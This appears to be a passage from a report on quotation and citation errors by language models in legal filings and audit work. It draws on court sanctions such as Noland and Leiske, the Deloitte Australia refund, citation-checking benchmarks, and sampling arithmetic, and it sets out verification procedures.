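Zhang and colleagues' judge was stricter than people, but the judge in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) was more lenient. That judge agreed with researchers 69% of the time on whether sources fully supported a claim, and in 85% of the disagreements it accepted a claim that the researchers had not.

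A judge can still be reliable on the task it was tested on. The judge in *Verified Misguidance* reached kappa values of 0.79 to 0.88 against the majority of three annotators. But *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) found that automatic measures may work on one dataset and not on another. Agreement between models also cannot replace human labels. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found no statistically clear difference between eight judges on factual support, but its "correct" labels came from six other models.

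Goo and colleagues offer a way to use an imperfect checker. Someone first collects n citations that people have found unsupported, and the checker gives each a support score. To catch at least a share 1 − α of future unsupported citations, the software flags every citation that scores no higher than the k-th lowest of those scores, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 unsupported examples and a target of 90%, k is 90. The guarantee holds only if the new citations resemble the examples, so examples from scientific papers wouldn't justify a threshold for leases. The software may also flag many good citations, which a person then has to read.

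For a contract or standard, the support judge should receive the whole section around each quotation, because otherwise it can't detect an exception that the quotation leaves out. Simple code can catch some distortions with less computation, for instance by flagging a claim that contains "must" or a number when the quotation doesn't. A person should read the flagged claims and every claim that a decision depends on.

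## Quotation errors in legal work

Lawyers ask language models for quotations in two kinds of task. In court filings, they quote authorities, mainly earlier judgments and statutes, to show what the law is. In contract review and disclosure (the exchange of documents before a trial), they extract clauses and statements from files they already have. The model can copy from an uploaded contract, but a lawyer who asks for a brief may supply only the facts of the dispute, and the model then has to find the authorities with a search tool or write them from memory.

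Judges publish the errors they find in filings, while errors in contract review usually stay inside the firm. The court cases therefore provide a lot of evidence about invented authorities but very little about how accurately models copy a document they have been given.

### Whether the model had the source

Liu and colleagues wrote 92 prompts based on real filings that contained invented citations. The prompts gave models only the facts. Eight generations of ChatGPT models produced over 8,000 case citations in response. The researchers counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or the reference belonged to a case with another name. The false citation rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. The researchers did not check quoted wording, so these rates exclude false quotations from correctly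 cited cases.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that reported error rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that retrieve sources. Those rates include false statements of any kind, so they don't measure misquotation specifically.

Court decisions often do not establish what source material the model had, and sometimes do not establish whether anyone used a model at all. In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer couldn't explain them but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where the cases came from. A public tracker of AI incidents still listed the case.

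### *Noland v. Land of the Free*

The best-documented case of false quotations is *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), a California Court of Appeal decision in a suit over unpaid wages and commissions. The opening brief by Noland's lawyer contained 23 quotations from cases, and the court found that 21 were fabricated. The reply brief contained many more fabricated quotations. Most of the cited cases existed, so checking only that they existed would have missed most of the false quotations.

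One of the invented quotations shows why they are tempting. The trial court had rejected the defendants' first motion for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) because they gave too little notice, then allowed a second. Noland argued that the law barred the second motion, and her brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* as holding that the bar applies "even when the prior motion was denied on procedural grounds". The quotation fit her situation exactly, but *Schimmel* never mentions summary judgment. The California Supreme Court's decision in *Le Francois v. Goel* settled the point against her.

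The quotation stated a rule that the argument needed but that did not exist in law. The court cited a bankruptcy judge's observation that models are more likely to invent authority when little or no real authority satisfies the request. If that is right, readers have the most reason to doubt the quotation that best supports a draft's argument.

The lawyer said that he hadn't known AI could fabricate authorities, that the errors were isolated, and that the underlying law was sound. The court accepted that he had not meant to deceive it but rejected the rest of his defense. It said attorneys have a "fundamental duty" to read the authorities they cite and confirm that those authorities support the point being made. Anyone who had read these cases would have noticed that the quoted words were not in them. The court also held that the appeal was frivolous and that the briefs broke a rule requiring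 lawyers to support their points with authority.

The court fined the lawyer $10,000, payable to the court, and ordered that his client and the State Bar receive copies of the opinion. It called the amount conservative because he had expressed remorse. The defendants received none of the money, partly because they had not alerted the court to the fabrications and apparently learned of them only from the court's order.

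Mixon, the managing attorney of the court's district, reports in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the lawyer used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then tried to check it with Claude, Gemini and Grok. Mixon concludes that AI cannot verify AI. That conclusion is too broad if the chatbots judged the quotations without access to the opinions, and neither Mixon nor the court reports that they had access. Software that can open the cited case does much better, as the benchmark results below show.

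### *Leiske v. Kidd*

The false quotations in *Noland* reached the court because nobody read the cases. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over who must advance legal fees, the lawyers knew about the errors but corrected them badly. Vice Chancellor Lori Will described the events in a July 1 order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026).

The plaintiffs filed a brief on January 22, 2026. Five days later, the defendants reported that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations. He filed a corrected brief that removed quotation marks from false statements of law but kept the statements.

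For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always share a financial interest with the companies they serve. *Perconti* concerns a person's use of corporate funds for his own benefit and does not contain that idea. Removing the quotation marks turned a fabricated quotation into a false paraphrase. A program that checks only text inside quotation marks would have passed the new version.

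The lawyer then complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will answered that there is "nothing to negotiate or compromise" when an attorney submits false citations.

Will based her reasoning on Rule 11 of the Court of Chancery. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal contentions, and a fictitious case is not existing law. Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candor. She wrote that they can't delegate either obligation to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. She ordered the lawyer and his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to explain why she should not sanction them, and specifically asked why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the flawed propositions.

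The lawyer and the firm apologized and asked the court not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. Will ruled on November 13. Will ordered the lawyer to pay the court $2,500 for carelessly failing to verify the brief but did not penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, which relies on a Law360 report.

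*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He was leading a test of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, and left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. Perplexity can look up sources, so the model wasn't necessarily writing from memory. It may have found pages that discussed a case without opening the opinion itself.

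### Who answers for the error

Courts generally hold the people who sign a brief responsible for its contents, even if another person or an AI wrote it. Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kansas fined four attorneys a total of $12,000 for signing documents with false citations and quotations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

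Lawyers who are evasive about AI errors can be faulted for the evasion as well as the carelessness. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in February for failing to verify a reply brief written largely by AI and for not being forthcoming about it afterwards. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who said fabricated quotations came from a draft filed by mistake and did not disclose that he had used AI. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor.

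Asking a model to correct its own quotations does not ensure that they are accurate. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a news report, describes a lawyer whose law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer had Claude correct the errors and submitted the result without reviewing it. Seven quotations in the filed brief were still missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

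The same judge granted part of the lawyer's motion, and the plaintiffs in *Leiske* won the ruling they had sought in the defective brief. In *Noland*, the court decided the appeal on its merits because nothing suggested that the client knew about the fabrications. A false quotation doesn't necessarily lose a case, since the court can look up the law itself, but the search takes time. Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025) reports that in another Delaware case, *An v. Archblock*, Will searched the Westlaw database and did not find the quoted words in any federal or state decision.

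Opposing lawyers don't reliably catch the errors. In one Eastern District of Pennsylvania case, the judge's chambers found eight places where a motion misused an authority or quoted it inaccurately, while the other side flagged one false quotation. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, advises lawyers to check their opponents' authorities as well as their own.

### What the case count measures

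Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known list of such cases. Vaquill (2026), a legal AI company, reported that the list contained 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an early notice of the database, gave a total of 121.

These totals cover every kind of invented content. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* labels errors as fabricated, misrepresented or "False Quotes", and one case can have several labels. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that first drew wide attention to the problem, lists ten fabricated authorities, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation. The only error listed for a Vermont case from November 2025 is a false quotation. Filtering the downloadable table by "False Quotes" would give the number of cases with false quotations, but the label doesn't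 distinguish a changed word from an invented sentence.

Charlotin's database records decisions in which a court dealt with the problem. It misses errors that nobody noticed, errors that lawyers corrected before a ruling, and errors in contract reviews that never reached a court. It probably also misses more false quotations than false cases, because a reader can discover that a case doesn't exist just by looking it up, but has to compare the texts to find a changed word. Many entries list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so the table can't show which products misquote most.

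The totals also don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The growth since the early count reflects some mixture of more AI use, more errors and more vigilant judges. The British count has the further problem of including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, which is how *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 in October.

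### How well software finds planted errors

To measure detection, researchers need filings in which they know every error. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They used five methods:

- For a false case, they combined a made-up series of law reports with random volume and page numbers.
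- For a mismatched name, they replaced either the case name or the reference with one from another real case.
- For a wrong page, they picked a number between the first page of the decision and the correct page.
- For a misquotation, a model replaced one or two words with synonyms.
- For a misrepresented holding (what the court decided), a model rewrote the brief's description so that it was wrong.

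They also added 300 descriptions of holdings that language models had written for an earlier study, checked them by hand against Westlaw, and found only 42 correct. Of the 4,499 citations in the whole set, 1,107 have an error, including 167 misquotations and 416 misrepresented holdings.

Five models were tested on 390 of the entries. Each worked as an agent that could take up to 30 steps to look up cases in CourtListener, search within an opinion and search the web. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8 and similar tools. The table shows the share of planted errors that four of the six systems found, and the share of their warnings that were correct.

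| | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False cases found | 100.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% | 58.1% |
| Mismatched names found | 100.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 49.1% |
| Misquotations found | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
| Misrepresented holdings found | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% | 45.8% |
| Wrong pages found | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| All errors found | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% | 41.1% |
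| Warnings that were correct | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% | 12.0% |

The other two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-27B, found 42.9% and 64.3% of the misquotations. All five models' percentages fit a test set with 42 misquotations, so GPT-5 missed only two.

GPT-5 found 84.4% of all errors with tools that gave it access to the opinions, and 58.2% without them. This supports a narrower version of Mixon's conclusion, that a model can't reliably verify a quotation it can't look up.

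However, most of GPT-5's warnings were false alarms, roughly one per excerpt. Some came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database, which couldn't match 132 of the test set's correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as errors, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. Missing page numbers in the stored opinions also help explain why every system did poorly at catching wrong page numbers.

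About a quarter of the benchmark's citations are wrong. A carefully prepared brief would have fewer errors, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings. If real errors were a tenth as common and false alarms stayed as common as in the benchmark, only about 6% of GPT-5's warnings and about a quarter of Claude Code's would be correct. The benchmark's excerpts have a median of only two citations, yet GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of them. The longest brief the researchers collected has over 1,000 citations.

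The agents also found 17 errors in the original briefs, five of them in quotations. One brief misquoted "jurisdiction of all" as "jurisdiction over all". Lawyers made quotation errors before they had language models, though errors like these are mostly harmless.

### One changed word in a contract

The benchmark's misquotations keep the meaning of the original, so they don't show how well a system would notice a change that shifts an obligation. Take an invented clause:

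> The Supplier shall repair a defective pump within 30 days of receiving written notice, unless the Customer caused the defect.

| Change in the quotation | What the clause would then mean |
|---|---|
| "shall" becomes "may" | The supplier can decline to repair the pump. |
| "written" disappears | A phone call may start the 30 days. |
| "30 days" becomes "30 business days" | The supplier has about six weeks. |
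| "defective" becomes "damaged" | A badly designed but undamaged pump may not qualify. |
| "unless" becomes "if" | The supplier has to repair only defects that the customer caused. |

A signed contract still applies when a lawyer's memo misquotes it, so a client who relies on the memo can fail to meet the contract's terms. If the misquotation leads a customer to believe that a phone call is enough, the customer may never send the written notice that the contract requires, and the supplier's duty to repair may never begin.

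The contract task in *When Copying Is Hard* supplied the source text and named the clauses to quote by their headings. The best model without special training scored 56%. A lawyer reviewing a contract often wants every clause on a subject, whatever its heading, so a model can also fail by missing one. Suppose a contract has 20 clauses that limit liability, and a model quotes 18 of them, 17 exactly. Then 94% of its quotations are exact, but it has exactly quoted only 85% of the clauses the lawyer needed. Searching the contract for the exact text of each quotation will reveal the misquoted clause but not the two missing ones. A firm can measure both rates by running the model on contracts that its lawyers have already reviewed by hand.

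Models can also misattribute accurate quotations from disclosed documents. Email chains repeat earlier messages, so one sentence may appear in a dozen files. A model can copy it perfectly but credit it to the person who forwarded it instead of the person who wrote it. Searching the cited email for the quotation would not reveal the error, because the forwarded email contains the same words.

### A review procedure

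These errors suggest an order of work that starts with cheap checks and ends with reading:

1. **Open the right source.** For a filing, that means the opinion itself, not a summary or another brief that quotes it. For a contract, it means the signed version and every amendment.

2. **Search for the exact words.** Software can do this for every quotation at once. The reviewer then looks at the text behind each ellipsis and bracket.

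3. **Check the citation.** The case name, court, year and page should all match. If a free database has no record of a case, the reviewer should try a commercial one before calling the citation false.

4. **Read the surrounding passage.** In a judgment, the reviewer needs to know whether the court is stating its own view or a party's argument, and whether a later decision has overruled it. In a contract, the reviewer reads the whole clause along with its definitions and the sections it refers to.

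5. **Compare the source with the claim.** This includes sentences that describe an authority without quoting it, which were the ones left uncorrected in *Leiske*.

6. **Correct errors from the source.** If the quoted words aren't there, the reviewer has to reconsider the argument that depended on them. Deleting the quotation marks or asking the model for a better quotation leaves that argument unchecked.

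7. **Search again after the last edit.** A model that shortens or polishes the final draft can change quotations that someone has already checked.

In contract review, the lawyer should also search the whole document for terms related to the question, such as "terminate", "expire" and "cancel", to find any clauses the model missed.

A junior colleague can do most of these steps, but the lawyer who signs the filing should do the last reading. The California Court of Appeal wrote that the attorney responsible for a filing must have "personally read and verified" every citation in it.

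### What checking costs

Whether a model saves time depends on how much checking its draft needs. The time left over is

S − n × c − e × r

where S is the drafting time saved, n is the number of citations, c is the time to check each one, e is the number of wrong citations and r is the time to replace one. Suppose a model saves ten hours on a brief with 40 citations, each check takes eight minutes, and each replacement takes 45. At GPT-5.1's error rate of 6.57%, between two and three citations would be false. Checking takes about five hours and 20 minutes and replacement about two hours, which leaves a saving of some two hours and 40 minutes. If the model had saved only six hours of drafting, the lawyer would lose time by using it.

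That calculation overstates the extra work the model creates if it counts work the lawyer had to do anyway. Lawyers must also read the cases they cite in briefs written by hand, and they do that reading while choosing the authorities. Compared with such a brief, the extra work is mainly the two hours of replacements. The apparent savings in *Noland* came largely from skipping the reading. However, the 6.57% figure doesn't include misquotations, so the true number of repairs could be higher.

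A model can save more time in contract review because the lawyer already has the source. Reading a 200-page contract at two minutes a page takes almost seven hours, while checking 50 quoted clauses at three minutes each takes two and a half. But the shorter review covers only the clauses the model quoted. It makes sense for routine contracts and for questions about a known clause. Someone should still read the whole contract when one missed clause could cost the client far more than the extra four hours of a lawyer's time, as in the purchase of a company.

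## Quotation errors in audit work

An audit compares what an organization does with what a rule requires. The auditor quotes the requirement from a standard, law or contract, quotes evidence from the organization's documents, and reports a finding if the two conflict. A language model that drafts the finding can misquote either the requirement or the evidence, and one wrong word can reverse the result.

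### How one word changes a finding

Suppose an invented safety standard contains this rule:

> The operator shall test each relief valve at least once every 12 months.

The procedure at a company's North plant reads "Technicians test each relief valve every 12 months." The South plant's procedure is the same except that the interval is 18 months. Only the North plant complies with the standard.

| Text that the model misquotes | Change | Result |
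|---|---|---|
| The standard | "12 months" becomes "6 months" | The auditor reports a false finding against North. |
| The standard | "12 months" becomes "18 months" | The auditor misses the breach at South. |
| The standard | "shall" becomes "should" | South seems only to have ignored a recommendation. |
| North's procedure | "12 months" becomes "18 months" | The auditor reports a false finding against North. |
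| South's procedure | "18 months" becomes "12 months" | The auditor misses the breach at South. |

Managers at North will probably object if they see a false finding against North in a draft of the report. A misquotation that hides a breach at South is more likely to remain in the final report, because nobody has the same reason to object to it.

An exact search will catch all five errors only if it is limited to the document being quoted, because the misquotation of South's procedure in the last row matches text in North's procedure word for word.

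The search also has to use the version of the procedure that was in force during the audit period, which is often in the past. If South adopted a 12-month interval after that period ended, an exact quotation from the current procedure would hide the breach. Some findings concern a missing rule, such as one about who signs the test record. The model then has nothing to quote, and someone has to read the procedure to confirm that the rule is missing.

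### General rules on evidence and records

International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 500, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, requires auditors of financial statements to consider whether information is relevant and reliable before they use it as evidence. The American counterpart for public companies is AS 1105, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Both standards treat original documents as generally more reliable than copies or digitized versions, whose reliability depends on the controls over how they are converted and maintained.

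A model's quotation is further from the original document than a scan, because the model has generated the words again from converted text. By the standards' reasoning, the evidence is the clause in the company's document, and until a person or program has compared the quotation with that clause, the quotation only helps an auditor find it.

Two other standards, ISA 230 and AS 1215, require the audit file to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what work the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. For a quotation that a model produced, that auditor would need at least the source's title and version, the location of the passage, and the result of checking the quotation against the source. A saved copy of the model's answer would not be enough, because it doesn't show what the source contains.

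These principles apply to a quotation as they do to an invoice or a bank letter. They include no separate test for quoted words, such as an exact match.

### The UK regulator's guidance on AI

The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, addresses language models directly in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for the technical teams that build AI tools inside audit firms. The council's announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator.

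The guidance lists five faults in a model's output: fabricated information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. An invented quotation is a fabrication, a changed word can be a distortion, and a quotation that stops before an exception is an omission. The guidance also warns about faults outside the model, including in software that reads scans or retrieves passages.

One of its two worked examples is a tool that summarizes the minutes of a company's board meetings:

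1. Software divides the minutes into sections and gives each one a stable identifier.
2. The model summarizes each meeting, looks for themes across all the meetings, and combines the results. Its instructions tell it to include only what is in the minutes and to cite the identifiers.
3. The auditor reads the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate, and looks more closely at cited sections that are surprising or affect the assessment of risk.
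4. The audit file records that the auditor used the tool and how its output affected the work.

According to the guidance, a model that has to cite a source for everything is less likely to make things up. That is plausible, but the guidance includes no measurements, and the weaker models in the clinical study often failed the quotation check even though they had to cite their sources. The firm in the example could also have code insert the text of each cited section, since the identifiers already exist.

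The second example relies much less on human reading. A tool searches a company's contracts for signs that the company may have recorded revenue incorrectly, such as refund terms or contingent payments. The model extracts the relevant passages, a later step evaluates those that need judgment, and a calculator gives each contract a risk score. The auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold.

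Suppose the threshold is ten points and a refund clause adds four. A contract that should score 12 will score eight if the model overlooks the clause or changes "refundable" to "non-refundable", and it will be left out of the sample. The example firm doesn't require anyone to check the classification of each contract, although auditors must stay alert for signs that the tool has rated the risk incorrectly. Auditors may never read a contract that the tool wrongly excludes, whereas a wrongly included one just adds some testing time. For terms as plain as "refund", an ordinary word search across all the contracts would be an easy second check.

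The guidance leaves the amount of checking to professional judgment, and a firm may approve a tool that makes some mistakes. That is reasonable for judgments about risk, which no program can settle, but less so for quotations, because software can compare every quoted word with the source. The guidance suggests fixed rules for outputs, such as requiring them to cite their sources. A rule requiring an exact search for each quotation would fit among these, but the guidance doesn't mention one. It also gives no measured error rates for any audit tool.

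According to a notice at the top of the guidance's web page, an AI tool converted the page from a PDF, no person has verified the result, and the PDF is the official version. One sentence on the page breaks off after "risks to system" and then begins again in slightly different words. An auditor who quotes the guidance should therefore copy from the PDF.

### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with legislation and policy, the kind of comparison an audit makes, but the work was formally advisory. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a companion to the final report, states that the firm did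 not follow Australian auditing and assurance standards.

The final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited *Amato v Commonwealth*, a court case about a welfare debt. On August 27, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the department a list of errors in the way the report used the case. The list appears in emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released:

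| In Deloitte's report | According to the journalist |
|---|---|
| Two sentences that the judge supposedly wrote in paragraphs 25 and 26 | The court's orders don't contain the sentences or any paragraph with those numbers. |
| A quotation credited to paragraph 30 | The words are in paragraph 9. |
| A case reference, used in three places | The reference belongs to an unrelated migration case. |
| "Justice Davis" | The judge's name is Davies. |

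The first row contains a fabricated quotation, and the second contains a real one credited to the wrong place. The fabricated quotation ends with the rule that a person's entitlements "cannot lawfully be reduced based on an assumption unsupported by evidence". It would have been ideal support if it had been real, as would the fabricated quotations in *Noland*.

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of September 2, which the Department of Finance released. With the department's consent, the team had used a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze the code. At the end of the project, it also used AI for two publishing tasks. It gave a tool a prepared summary of the *Amato* case and asked for a shorter version, and it supplied a list of sources and draft citations and asked the tool to complete and format them.

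Both tasks can lead to errors. A model that receives only a summary can't copy the court's words unless the summary includes them, and a model that has to "complete" a citation may guess the missing details. In its letter, Deloitte attributes errors in footnotes and references to the AI tools, but it doesn't trace the invented quotation to either task. A person could also have put the quotation in the original summary.

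### Checks that missed the quotation

Several people had reviewed the report before the journalist found the quotation. On July 1, a department official sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems, including links in three footnotes that led to "page not found" errors, each of which was a reason to look for the source. Deloitte told the finance department that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others.

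On August 22, the journalist asked about four academic works that seemed not to exist or had the wrong title. Deloitte replied to the department the same day that the errors were limited to footnotes and the reference list and "in no way impact or affect the substantive content" of the report. The question about the *Amato* quotation came five days later.

The department also checked the references. In a table, it marked each source "Accurate" or "Review required" and noted problems such as a misspelled name, a wrong year or a work that nobody could find. It flagged an *Amato* footnote because the official couldn't find the case under the reference given. But the table has no column for whether quoted words appear in the source, or whether the source supports the sentence that cites it. An exact search for the quoted words would have revealed a problem in either document, because they don't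 appear in the *Amato* orders or, presumably, in the migration case that the reference leads to.

### Corrections and refund

Deloitte's letter of August 22 listed replacements for 11 footnotes. Six of them had cited different pages of a nonexistent book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Deloitte replaced all six with the same real chapter, which she co-wrote with two others, and gave no page numbers. It replaced a nonexistent article on social security, attributed to Carolyn Adams, with her real article on the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office and a second source by other authors.

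Deloitte kept the claims and looked for new sources to support them. The new sources may do so, but readers can't easily check without page numbers. An audit finding should follow from the evidence, so a finding that stays the same when its evidence changes needs a fresh review. The lawyer in *Leiske* made a similar mistake in his corrected brief.

The September letter promised to correct further errors found in a full review. The department replaced the companion statement on September 26, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* page (2025). According to Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025), a revised final report followed in early October, after Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, told the media that the original was full of fabricated references. Fortune (2025) reports that the new version disclosed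 the use of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, and stated that the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations.

Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of a contract worth about A$440,000, or 22%. The exact amount comes from an Australian Greens press release, *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), which cites the finance department's answer at a Senate hearing. A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that the refund was over A$97,000. On October 14, Deloitte (2025) apologized in a letter to the head of the employment department. By December, the finance department was reviewing the firm's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

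Deloitte has judged that the findings of its own report still hold. It may be right, since much of the work was an examination of code, but the invented quotation concerned the legal standard that the code had to be judged against. The released documents don't show how many quotations the 237-page report contained, so an error rate can't be calculated from this case.

After the refund, the firm had problems with another AI-assisted report. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, that the state of Western Australia wanted its money back for a report on universities that contained fake references and wrong sums.

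### Why a random sample misses errors

Auditors often test a sample when they can't examine everything. For quoted words, a sample is a poor choice. Suppose a report contains 400 quotations and the model misquotes 1% of the time. The report then has four misquotations on average. If exactly four are wrong and a reviewer checks 40 at random, the chance of missing all four is

(360/400) × (359/399) × (358/398) × (357/397) ≈ 65.5%

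Each fraction is the chance that one more misquotation falls among the 360 quotations that the reviewer doesn't check. Larger samples help, but slowly:

| Quotations checked | Chance of finding none of the four errors | Chance of finding all four |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 65.5% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 0.4% | 31.5% |
| 400 | 0% | 100% |

The reviewer would have to check 395 quotations for a 95% chance of finding all four errors. Even if a sample of 40 contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 7.5% by the 3/n rule.

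In an audit with 400 quotations, software can search for all of them in seconds if it has accurate text and the right version of each source. The team can then focus on reading each quotation in context and checking that it supports the claim. At five minutes per quotation, checking all 400 would take more than 33 hours. A team with ten hours could check 120, such as the 80 behind the most serious findings and 40 chosen at random from the other 320.

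Sampling is more useful here because a person has to do the reading. If four of the 40 random quotations don't support their claims, the error rate among the rest could be anywhere from roughly 3% to 24%, and the team should read more of them. It should read the requirement and the evidence for each finding together, because the comparison can be wrong even when each quotation is fair. The random sample should also include comparisons in which the tool found no problem, such as the South plant's, which reviewers would otherwise never check.

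As in contract review, a firm can measure its own tool's error rates on files that people have already reviewed. It should count misquotations, false findings and missed breaches separately. The original auditors may have missed some breaches, so people should investigate each disagreement before counting it against the tool.
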